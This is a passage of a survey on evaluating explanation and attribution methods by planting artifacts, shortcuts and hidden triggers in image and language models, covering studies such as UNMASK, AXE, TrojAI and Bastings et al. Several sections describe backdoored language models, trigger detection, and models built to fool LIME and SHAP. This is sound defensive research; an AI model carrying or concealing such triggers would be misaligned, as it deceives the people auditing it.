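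In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were all changed to a randomly chosen article. When the informative articles were in the first half, the first model that Zhou and colleagues trained put all its attention on them. They then trained ten more models, which showed that the first result was a lucky one. Over all 11 models, the informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0%, slightly less than the 12.6% that went to the uninformative ones.

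Rationale models did much better. A rationale model has a selector that picks out some of the words and a classifier that sees only those words. On the first test, almost all of these models selected articles nearly as well as possible. The exception was a model allowed to select very few words, which tended to take the first few words of the review but still selected some articles. All the articles in a review carry the same information, so one is enough for an accurate prediction, and a faithful rationale need not include the rest.

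On the harder test, the selected words were still almost all articles, but some came from the uninformative half, especially when the selector had been trained by reinforcement learning. By design, a rationale model predicts only from the selected words, but not every selected word necessarily contributes to the prediction, so a person reading the rationale could still suspect the wrong articles.

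Label reassignment gives the tester a stronger guarantee than the original staining procedure, but at r = 0.5 the model has nothing to learn except the artifact. This is unrealistic, since a cancer detector that picks up a timestamp will usually have learned something about cancer too. Higher values of r are more realistic, but then the tester knows only a range for the correct attribution.

### Examples where the cue contradicts the label

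One can also leave the training data unchanged and look for examples that separate a suspected cue from the correct answer. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) developed this check for cues that occur naturally in datasets, but the logic also applies to planted ones. Its main task was natural language inference on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, where one of the three labels is "contradiction". Words such as "never" are more common in contradictions, so a model might learn to answer "contradiction" whenever such a word appears.

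They first find pairs that contain the cue but whose true label is not the one associated with it. They then measure how often the model gives the associated label anyway, and compare this with a control rate from examples without the cue. To use invented numbers, a model might wrongly answer "contradiction" for 20% of the non-contradictory pairs that contain a negation and 8% of those that don't. That would suggest the model relies on negation, but it wouldn't prove it, because sentences with negations may also differ in length, subject or difficulty.

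The second step is therefore to edit the cue out. One language model makes a small change that removes the cue but keeps the relationship between the sentences. A program then confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the edit preserved the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure how far the classifier's probability for the cue's label falls. In a manual audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

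They applied both steps to ten cues in two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, each trained on MNLI. All ten cues passed the first step on both models. Nine passed the second on BERT, but only six did on RoBERTa. For the three cues that BERT used and RoBERTa did not, RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than three points, and the results were consistent with no effect. Both models had the same training data, so a tester could not have determined which model relied on a cue by checking whether the cue was in the data.

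The cue with the strongest statistical link to its label failed on both models. It paired a word like "always" in the first sentence with a word like "never" in the second, and the odds of a contradiction were about ten times higher with the cue than without it (odds ratio 10.01). Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee reliance. The general point is right, but this cue is weak evidence for it because the models may well use the cue. Removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by an average of 7.4 points, more than for two of the cues that passed on BERT. It presumably failed because the effect was not statistically significant, and the cue appeared in only 1% of contradictions.

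In their sentiment tests, none of the five cues they could test on one collection of film reviews, and none of eight on another, passed the second step. The cues were words like "stupid" and "excellent", and these results show that the particular word was not essential, but not that the model ignored it. An edit that removes "stupid" has to leave the review negative, so the editor may replace it with something like "dreadful". If the model treats both words as signs of a bad review, its prediction will barely change, even if it relied on "stupid" before the edit. The editing rule therefore reintroduces the correlated-feature problem.

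Ravuru and Srivastava point out that an edit can't hold everything else in a sentence fixed. By default, they also remove all the verified cues in an example together, so the measured change may exaggerate the effect of any one cue. In a separate task on toxic comments, all ten cues passed when removed together with others, but one, interjections, no longer passed on BERT when the editor had to remove a single cue and keep the rest.

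A tester who has planted a stain can easily adopt the first step. The original procedure already selects examples of this kind but doesn't include the control rate. If a stained model labels 90% of favourable reviews containing the planted words as negative, the tester should also measure how often it mislabels favourable reviews without them. Even then, the results would be identical for "wi" and "fi", because every review has both or neither. Only an intervention that separates the two words could show which one the model uses.

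### Models that predict alike for different reasons

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection to scoring explanations against an ideal answer. Two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. If the tester fixes one correct explanation for each input, an explainer scores well by giving that explanation for both models, even though it must be wrong about at least one of them. This violates a requirement the paper calls "model relativism", which is that an explanation should depend on the model it explains.

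Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, develop the point for Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that perform alike but may work quite differently inside. People often use explanations to choose between these models, for instance to find out which one uses race or gender. A test that rewards giving the same explanation for every model in the set would favour explanation methods that hide these differences.

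Their alternative, AXE, takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and tries to recover the model's predictions from those features alone. It finds the items in the dataset that are most similar on those features and checks whether the model gave them the same label. The better the recovery, the higher the explanation's score. AXE needs no ideal explanation and never runs the model on artificial inputs.

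The main experiment used models that decided by race or gender but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so both explainers attributed the decisions to harmless features. In all ten settings, AXE gave a higher score to explanations that named the protected feature than to those that named a decoy. Two older measures, which change features and record how far the output moves, failed in half of their 20 comparisons. AXE is a useful defence against this kind of deception, but its validation depended on a planted answer. Rawal and colleagues could tell which explanations were correct because they knew which feature the models had been built to use.

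AXE also does not solve the problem of "wi" and "fi". The two words appear in the same reviews, so each predicts the model's output equally well, and explanations that name either one get the same score. AXE measures how well features predict a model's output, but a model may not use a feature that predicts its output well. Because AXE uses only the model's predictions on the dataset, it can't distinguish a model that uses "wi" from one that uses "fi" if their predictions are identical. It can't give the same explanation a high score for the first and a low score for the second, so it fails the standard of model relativism when two models differ only in their mechanism.

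The objection still applies to data staining if the tester checks only whether the model agrees with the rule. A model that reacts to "SIM" and one that reacts to "card" could both pass, and the tester would grade the explanations of both against "SIM". A reliance check answers the objection by removing the second model before grading starts. Label reassignment goes further, because any model that clearly beats the accuracy ceiling must use the planted region. These models may differ in other ways, but the tester can fairly expect an explanation of any of them to point to that region.

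Two models may also make identical predictions while using different parts of the region. For example, one might recognise a watermark by its first letter and the other by its last. Zhou and colleagues can ignore this difference because they add up the attribution over the whole region. To grade explainers letter by letter, a tester would also need to find out which letter each model uses.

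## How should a tool's answer be scored?

Even when a model is known to rely on a planted artifact, the tester has to decide what counts as finding it. For the cancer detector that relies on a timestamp in the corner of its X-rays, one tool might produce a heat map that is brightest in that corner, while another might lead its user to write, "The model relies on a timestamp." Both answers are right, but the written one gives a developer much more information and is harder to reach by accident.

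### Five levels of recovery

The minimum test, which Zhou and colleagues used, is whether the tool highlights the right region. Passing it shows that the tool found where the model gets its information, but not what that information is, since the model might be using the timestamp's digits or just reacting to white pixels on a dark background.

A stricter test is whether the tool ranks the planted feature near the top of its list of candidates. *ToxScreen* (2026), which looks for planted triggers in language models, tests the tokens (words and parts of words) in a model's vocabulary and ranks them by how often each produces the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, so luck can't explain this. But many other high-ranking candidates were generic strings that get around a model's safeguards.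 Someone who didn't already know the trigger would need a further test to tell it apart from those.

Next, the tester can ask the investigator, the person or language model that uses the tool's output, to name the artifact. A developer who has the name can search the training data for it. The tester has to decide beforehand how close the name must be to count as correct. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), obsessive talk about Harry Potter set off a planted behaviour. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to Harry Potter. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". The method ranked that question second, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise. An investigator could reasonably answer "Harry Potter", and a lenient tester would accept it, but the question would not set off the planted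 behaviour.

A broad answer can also be the accurate one. *ToxScreen* tested a trigger made of many expressions for one concept and recovered only the general class. Expressions from that class that were never used in training also worked as triggers, so the model had apparently learned the class itself.

Naming the artifact doesn't tell the developer what it does, so a tester can also require the tool to state the rule. For the two-word stain in the phone reviews, a tool could correctly name "cousin" and "screen" without showing that both words must be present, or that they make the model answer "negative".

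The most demanding test is to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, which is how *Pando* (2026) scores investigators of language models. The test's value depends on which inputs the tester chooses. Suppose both planted words are needed to trigger the behaviour, but an investigator believes either one is enough. If each word appears independently in one review out of 20, only 9.5% of reviews contain exactly one of them, so the wrong rule and the right one agree on more than 90% of randomly chosen reviews. To distinguish the two rules, the tester has to include plenty of reviews with just one of the words.

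Good predictions don't prove that the tool helped, either, because an investigator who has seen some of the model's answers can copy the answer given to the most similar input. Some models' answers also reveal the trained behavior directly. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes language models trained to have race or gender biases in clinical tasks, and an AI agent that tried to find the biases. When the agent had no access to the models' internals, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's answers stated the bias. A tester therefore needs to know how well the investigator does without the tool.

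### What would a random answer score?

Recall, the share of the planted words that an explainer finds, also needs a baseline. If a review has n distinct words and the explainer may name b of them, a random ranking puts any given planted word in its top b with probability b/n. With 100 distinct words and a budget of five, expected recall is therefore 0.05, however many words the tester planted. If the stain has two words, the same random ranking finds at least one of them 9.8% of the time and both 0.2% of the time.

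The baseline is higher for short texts. In a review with 20 distinct words it is 0.25, so a recall of 0.25 is no better than chance there, though it would be five times chance in the longer review. The tester should therefore average the baselines of the individual reviews, not calculate one baseline from their average length. If half the reviews have 20 distinct words and half have 180, the average of 100 words would give a baseline of 0.05, but the correct figure is about 0.14. For heat maps, the baseline is the region's share of the image.

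Beating a random ranking is weak evidence that a tool works, because a tool that doesn't use the model can do it if the planted words share a trait, such as being rare.

### Recall and precision

A tool that flags every word in a review has a recall of 1, because it flags all the planted words along with the rest. Its precision, the share of flagged words that are planted, can still be very low. In a 100-word review with two planted words, its precision is 0.02. A tool that flags only four words, including both planted ones, has the same recall but a precision of 0.5.

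*AttributionLab* combines the two numbers into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The tool that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.04, and the one that flags four words gets 0.67. Scoring against a planted answer can rank methods very differently from tests without a known answer. In one of *AttributionLab*'s synthetic tasks, Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, ranked first of eight methods on a deletion test but seventh by F1.

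Sippy and colleagues prevented tools from flagging everything by fixing the number of words they name. Precision then adds nothing to the count of planted words found, because two planted words in a list of five always give a precision of 0.4. But the explainer must name five words even when the model has no fault.

### Why the tool must also run on clean models

If an explainer ranks "cousin" and "screen" highly for a stained model, the tester should also run it on the same review with a clean model. An explainer that ranks them just as highly for the clean model is responding to something about the words, and its perfect recall on the stained model means little. Sippy and colleagues scored explainers only on stained models, so they can't rule this out. The worry is realistic because *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* cites a 2018 finding that some attribution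 maps look identical after researchers randomize the model's internal numbers.

Testers should also check whether the clean model relies on the planted word, because it may do so legitimately, as a sentiment model does with "excellent". If it does, an explainer that highlights the word isn't raising a false alarm.

Another way to provoke false alarms is to add a distractor only after training. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) describes tests that add a bright pixel to the corner of test images from one class and insert the word "peach" into test sentences. The models could not have learned to associate these distractors with a label. They might still react to an unfamiliar pixel, so an explainer could be correct to assign it some importance.

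Testing a tool on clean models as well can change how its result looks. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a detector that repeatedly feeds a language model's output back to it as input to try to surface a planted trigger. The detector reported one trigger in 190 attempts on a tampered version of Llama-3.2, and two in 193 on the clean version. Without the clean model, the one trigger might have been counted as a small success. The detector did better on tampered Qwen-3, reporting 10 triggers in 142 attempts, and the two reports on clean Llama-3.2 were its only false alarms in 1,185 attempts across all six clean models.

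A tester can always train a clean model for comparison, but someone checking a model in ordinary use may not have one. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) criticizes most existing detectors of planted triggers for needing known clean models to set their thresholds, since anyone who had a clean model could use it instead. Several detectors also try to reconstruct the trigger, but the paper notes that none of the work it reviews showed that the reconstruction matched the planted one, even though a detector can correctly flag a model as faulty and still misidentify the fault.

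### How many alarms are right?

The value of an alarm also depends on how common faults are. Suppose a tool flags 80% of faulty models and 20% of clean ones, and one model in ten is faulty. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are faulty and the tool flags 80 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 clean models. Only 80 of its 260 alarms are right, or about 31%. In general:

share of alarms that are right = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

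Here d is the share of faulty models that the tool flags, f is the share of clean models that it flags, and p is the share of all models that are faulty. The tool is still useful because only 20 of the 740 models it doesn't flag are faulty, so an unflagged model has a 2.7% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% before the test.

Benchmarks usually contain a much higher share of faulty models than this. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes test sets with 10 poisoned and 10 benign models for each type of language model. If half the models are faulty, 80% of the same tool's alarms are right. The report gives one detector's ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. This score doesn't depend on the share of faulty models, so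 it makes results easier to compare, but a user can't work out from it what share of a tool's alarms are right.

For 80% of alarms to be right when one model in ten is faulty, the tool could flag only about 2.2% of clean models. Ten clean models are far too few to establish such a low rate. A tool that flags 20% of clean models would still have about an 11% chance of raising no false alarms on ten. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.2%, a tester would need to run the tool on more than 130 clean models without a false alarm.

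### Known, unknown and unused artifacts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, counted false alarms in their scoring. Their three image collections contained 12,282 training X-rays of hands, sorted into five stages of growth from infancy to after puberty; 5,778 training X-rays of knees, sorted into five grades of arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted an artifact in one class of each collection, either a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They trained small six-layer networks and a larger standard network, ResNet-50, with five random seeds for each condition.

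To check reliance, they took images without the artifact that the model did not assign to the planted class, added the artifact, and counted how many moved to that class:

reliance score = P(model predicts class j with the artifact, given that it did not predict j without it)

If a model places 160 hand X-rays outside the pre-puberty class and adding the tag moves 140 of them into it, the model's score is 0.875. Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as stained if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts.

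Their measures compare explanations for stained and clean models. Let x be an image without the artifact and x⁺ the same image with it. E_s is the explanation for the stained model, E_c is the explanation for the clean model, and S measures similarity. T is the correct explanation, which gives importance only to the artifact.

- Known signal detection: K-SSD = S(E_s(x⁺), T). A high value means that the explanation finds the artifact when it is in the image.
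- Cause for concern: CCM = S(E_s(x), E_c(x)). This represents a user who doesn't know the artifact and sees only ordinary images. A high value means that the stained model's explanations look normal.
- False alarm: FAM = S(E_c(x⁺), E_s(x⁺)). A high value means that the clean model's explanations resemble the stained model's when the artifact is present.
- False alarm against the correct answer: FAM-GT = S(E_c(x⁺), T). A high value means that the explanation blames the artifact even though the model doesn't use it.

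For heat maps, S was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 if they are identical. Adebayo and colleagues counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They tested gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a variant of gradient saliency that passes only positive signals back through the network.

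### Heat maps that blame an unused tag

All four methods found the hospital tag to some extent, and Guided Backprop had the highest similarity to the correct map (K-SSD) on every collection. But the maps for clean models also highlighted the tag. In each cell of this table, the first number is the stained model's K-SSD, and the second is the clean model's similarity to the correct map (FAM-GT).

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
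|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The gap between the two numbers matters more than the size of the first. On the dog photographs, gradient saliency matched the correct map better for models that ignored the tag than for models that relied on it. Guided Backprop would rank first on detection alone, but it also had the highest FAM-GT on every dataset. Earlier research cited by Adebayo and colleagues found that methods of its type are insensitive to a network's higher layers, which may be why it highlights a conspicuous tag whether or not the model relies on it.

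The methods did much worse on the blurred background than on the tag. K-SSD ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur and from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. The models had to pass the same reliance threshold, so weak reliance on the blur is an unlikely explanation. An additional table in the paper's appendix gives much higher similarities for blur on the hand X-rays, from 0.49 to 0.92, but the paper doesn't define that table's labels, and the main text is consistent with the low figures. Even a perfect heat map would only show that the background matters, and the user would still have to work out that the reason was blur.

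The evidence on unknown artifacts is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the CCM that heat maps of ordinary images don't reveal reliance on the tag. Yet for every method except Guided Backprop, the CCM for the tag was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so the stained and clean models' maps looked different. The stain could have caused this difference, or it could be normal variation between two networks trained from different random seeds. Comparing clean models with other clean models would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

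### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model's prediction depends on a concept chosen by the user. The user supplies images of the concept, such as a hospital tag, and TCAV finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates them from other images. It then measures how much the class score changes along that direction. When the user tested for the planted artifact, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but struggled with blur. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, statistical tests found no significant difference between stained and clean models. Adebayo and colleagues judged TCAV less prone to false alarms than heat maps.

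*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept directions often classify images accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. If all the tagged examples came from one scanner, for instance, a "tag" direction might partly represent the scanner.

A variant called ACE cuts images into segments and tests those, so the user doesn't need to choose concepts. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, it isolated the tag in only 25% of images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

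The last method, influence functions, ranks training images by their effect on the model's error for a given test image. When the test image was tagged, more of the top-ranked training images were tagged in stained models, which helps someone who already suspects the tag. But staining also raised a common quality score for these rankings, the share of top-ranked images from the same class as the test image, so a user who relied on that score would trust the faulty model more. The score probably rose because all the tagged training images belong to one class.

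### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible artifacts and others did not. A control group saw only the model's predictions. These are the median ratings:

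| Shown to participants | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Stained, no warning | Stained, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants rejected the stained model only when they had both a warning and TCAV. This conclusion depends on treating a median rating of 2 as a rejection and 3 as undecided. With either TCAV or SmoothGrad, the stained model's median was one point below the clean model's, whether or not participants had a warning. The explanations may therefore have raised some suspicion even without a warning. But a lower rating doesn't show that anyone identified the artifact, so it is weaker evidence of recovery than a participant correctly naming it.

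### Can the similarity scores be trusted?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these measures have no clear chance baseline. They made artificial heat maps for a simple task with shapes and a stripe. Maps of pure noise had a K-SSD of 0.965, close to the perfect map's 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues, in contrast, had found almost no similarity between random images. The disagreement may arise because SSIM depends on settings such as the assumed range of pixel values. This dependence also means that a score of 0.65 can mean different things in different experiments.

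Cardozo and colleagues instead train a classifier to judge whether an explanation came from a stained or a clean model. For each artifact, they trained 100 models of each kind, used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5. Noise maps scored 0.512 and ideal maps 0.823. This method also deals with variation between random seeds, because a difference that appears between any two networks won't help the classifier on models it has never seen.

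With Integrated Gradients, accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.83 on one collection of simple shapes and at least 0.98 on another, even when the artifact was faint noise spread over the whole image. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that heat maps often contain a lot of information that people can't see about a stain. But their classifier learned from thousands of explanations marked "stained" or "clean", all involving the same artifact, and a developer looking for an unknown fault has no such examples.

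## How well do feature-attribution methods find planted artifacts?

Feature-attribution methods have their easiest job when the artifact is in the input they explain, because they only have to point to it. Researchers have tested this on text, photographs and sound recordings, and the results vary widely. One method found a planted word every time in one language model but missed it 71% of the time in another. Most of the evidence dates from 2021 and 2022 and comes from models that are tiny by today's standards, so the reasons the scores changed between tests are more useful than the scores themselves.

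### Three kinds of shortcut in text

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues at Google Research, begins with a film-review sentence containing the word "eastwood". The researchers used four attribution methods to explain one model's prediction for the sentence. A version of gradient saliency gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two other methods gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected the model of judging films by the people in them could not tell from these scores whether it did.

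To find out which methods deserve trust, Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut, all made from invented tokens:

- Single token: the token #0 or #1 gives the label.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 gives the label only if another invented token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: #0 and #1 both appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-token artifacts imitate shortcuts that models have learned by accident. For example, models trained on film reviews can learn to ignore most of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Neither the "3" alone nor the same words scattered across the review would express that rating.

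They planted each shortcut in three text datasets: SST2, which has short extracts from film reviews, averaging about 20 tokens; IMDb, which has reviews about ten times longer; and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. To make a synthetic example with an ordered pair, they copied a random text, inserted the two tokens at random positions in a random order, and set the label to match the order. They added enough of these examples to make each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that one token alone would not reveal the label.

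The label of a synthetic example is unrelated to the meaning of its text. This is equivalent to the label reassignment of Zhou and colleagues with r = 0.5, but applied to only a sixth of the data. A model that ignores the planted tokens therefore has an expected accuracy of 50% on a test set of synthetic examples, and the clean models scored exactly that. The stained models scored at least 99.7%. They also stayed within about 0.6 points of the clean models on ordinary texts, so they had learned the real task as well as the shortcut.

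In many synthetic examples, the text happens to support the planted label, so the model could be using both the text and the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test on examples where the shortcut always contradicts the original label, and got very similar results.

### The scores

The main measure is precision at k, the share of an explainer's k highest-ranked tokens that were planted. Here k is the number of planted tokens, which is one for the single-token shortcut and two for the others, so precision equals recall. A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the list a reader has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens.

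They tested the methods on an LSTM, a network that processes text token by token, with 5.4 million parameters, and on BERT, which has 109 million. Besides LIME, gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients, they tested gradient times input, which multiplies each token's gradient by its embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token). The table averages their reported precision figures over the three collections.

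| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, from zero | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, from a placeholder | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
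| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A random ranking averages between 0.03 and 0.06 on the LSTM, so every method is far better than chance. But a tester who used only the LSTM and the single-token shortcut would find gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LIME tied. Sippy and colleagues had likewise found that one-word stains didn't separate their explainers. The three methods' scores differ once the shortcut involves a second token, and most of the scores change again with BERT.

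Some individual results were worse than the averages. For the token in context on IMDb, gradient times input had a precision of 0.35 on the LSTM and a mean rank of 212, compared with a mean rank of 161 for a random ranking. At least one of the planted tokens must usually have been near the bottom of the list. This method can give negative scores, so it probably scored one token as evidence against the label that the two tokens had jointly produced.

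Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 version of gradient saliency for finding simple token combinations in BERT, although some earlier researchers dismissed it because its scores are never negative. They suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy than the LSTM's because BERT has residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged. They trained each model only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

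### Small choices with large effects

The first two rows of the table use the same gradients but turn them into scores differently. A token's gradient is a list of hundreds of numbers, one for each dimension of the token's embedding. One method takes the mean of these numbers, and the other takes their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose gradients have only four numbers, and a planted token has the gradient (0.9, −0.8, 0.1, −0.2) while an ordinary word has (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The model is much more sensitive to the planted token, but its positive and negative numbers cancel out, so its mean is 0 and the ordinary word ranks higher with a mean of 0.1. The L2 norm ranks them correctly, with 1.22 for the planted token and 0.2 for the ordinary word. On BERT, switching from the mean to the L2 norm is enough to raise average precision from about 0.4 to more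 than 0.9. Bastings and colleagues think using the mean explains why another group found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

Integrated Gradients needs a starting point that represents "no information". When the planted artifact was a single token on IMDb, the method's precision on BERT was 0.99 with BERT's mask token as the starting point, 0.59 with a vector of zeros, and 0.28 with the padding token that fills up short texts. Precision also depends on whether the method explains the model's probability or the raw score from which it is computed. For a single token on the Wikipedia comments, with the mask token as the starting point, precision was 0.70 with the raw score and 0.28 with the probability.

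On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores as gradient times input. The paper doesn't explain why, but BERT's design suggests a reason. Gradient times input measures the effect of making a token's vector slightly longer or shorter, and the path from zero to the full vector also changes only its length. BERT rescales its input vectors to a standard size before the first layer, which removes most of the effect of length. If the researchers took their gradients before that step, both methods were measuring changes in length that BERT largely discards.

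LIME's precision depends on which token replaces a deleted word. For the token in context on SST2, its precision on BERT was 0.88 with the token for unknown words and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues point out that the unknown-word token appears in BERT's training on the task, but the mask token does not. Hase and colleagues described this problem with unfamiliar placeholders. LIME also needs enough altered copies of the text. On the Wikipedia comments, its precision for a single token rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000.

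### A shortcut that only sometimes wins

An invented token that always dictates the label is an extreme case. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead used the names of actors in film reviews. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and about 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name. The model was GPT-2, released in 2019. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they replaced the actor with the "bad" one, so the name often changed the answer but didn't fully control it. When 1% of the training reviews contained planted names, the model got every such altered review wrong.

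They then inserted either the "bad" actor's name or a random name of the same length and gender into 1,000 positive reviews, and measured how well each explainer's scores separated the two. The random names check for false alarms, because an explainer that highlights every name would fail the test. LIME separated the names better than Integrated Gradients did, as expected from the BERT results.

Eshuijs and colleagues' own method, Head-based Token Attribution, did too. It looks for attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, whose output pushes the model towards one label. It then traces that push back to the tokens it came from. This takes one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. They tested the method only on names, and they warn that it could mislead when the model processes the whole sentence properly, because the information behind its prediction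 may collect at the final full stop, which the method would then highlight.

### Patches on photographs

Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) ran the main early test on images in *What Do You See?* They planted patches in 36 classifiers based on three networks trained on ImageNet (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet). Half of the classifiers had a single trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The others had eight triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape, each leading to a different wrong label. The patch was either always in the bottom right corner or in a random place.

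They compared seven methods. Four use gradients: gradient saliency, Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM. The other three (occlusion, feature ablation, and LIME) alter the image and measure how the model's output changes. Occlusion here slides a blank window across the image, and feature ablation blanks out blocks of a fixed grid.

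Lin and colleagues checked reliance on the patch image by image, using only photographs that the model classified correctly without the patch and assigned to the planted label with it. This is a good check, but it may have left very few images in some tests. For VGG-16 with randomly placed shapes, every method's recovery rate is a multiple of one quarter, and for ResNet-50 every rate is a multiple of one seventh, so these rates may come from as few as four and seven photographs.

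To score a heat map, they ran an edge detector on it and drew the smallest box that contained all the edges. They then compared the box with the true position of the patch:

overlap = area in both the box and the patch / area in either one

Overlap (intersection over union) can be misleading on its own, because a box that misses half of the patch can score higher than one that contains all of it. A square patch 40 pixels wide covers 1,600 pixels. A square box 60 pixels wide that contains the whole patch covers 3,600 pixels, so it scores 0.44. A box around exactly half of the patch scores 0.5.

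They therefore added a recovery rate, which is how often the model returned to the correct label after they replaced the pixels inside the box with those of the original photograph. A box around the entire image would score perfectly because it would restore everything, so this measure is no use on its own either. They also measured the recovery difference, the share of pixels that still differ from the original after the repair.

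### Did six of the seven methods fail?

Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME could uncover the whole trigger and that six other methods failed to. The recovery rates partly support this. LIME had the best rate on eight of the 18 classifiers with one trigger and on 14 of the 18 with eight triggers, often reaching 100%.

LIME had the highest overlap score on only two of the 36 classifiers. On classifiers with one trigger, its average overlap was 0.43, below Guided Grad-CAM's 0.51, and each of the seven methods came first at least once. With the eight differently shaped triggers, LIME's overlap was between 0.13 and 0.18, while its recovery rate was between 0.75 and 1. A box about six times as large as the trigger would produce roughly these scores. LIME's explanations were the most useful for removing the trigger, but a person looking at them would often have seen a region much larger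 than the trigger.

The size and position of the patch also changed how the methods ranked. On VGG-16, the overlap for gradient saliency fell from 0.54 to 0.27 as a corner patch grew from 20 to 60 pixels, because the method highlighted only the edges of large patches. On AlexNet with randomly placed patches, it rose from 0.57 to 0.74. Occlusion's overlap on VGG-16 was 0.54 for a 60-pixel patch in the corner, but 0.10 when the patch could be anywhere in the image. Lin and colleagues attribute this to occlusion's fixed window and step size, which don't adapt to changes in the patch's position. They used each method's default settings and acknowledge that other settings might have worked better.

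In a later test, a different method, occlusion, did best. Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with patches 64 pixels wide in random places, and measured how closely each map correlated with the patch's true position. Their baseline was a simple edge detector, which ignores the model. They had blurred the edges of the patches during training so that the network would not just learn to react to sharp edges. Most methods struggled to beat the edge detector, and only occlusion did so consistently.

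Lin and colleagues had already tested occlusion, although Casper and colleagues knew of no earlier debugging test that included it. With randomly placed patches of nearly the same size, occlusion had the lowest overlap of all seven methods on two of the three networks. The window settings may explain the disagreement, and so may the scoring, because a correlation uses the whole map, while one stray edge can stretch a box across half the image.

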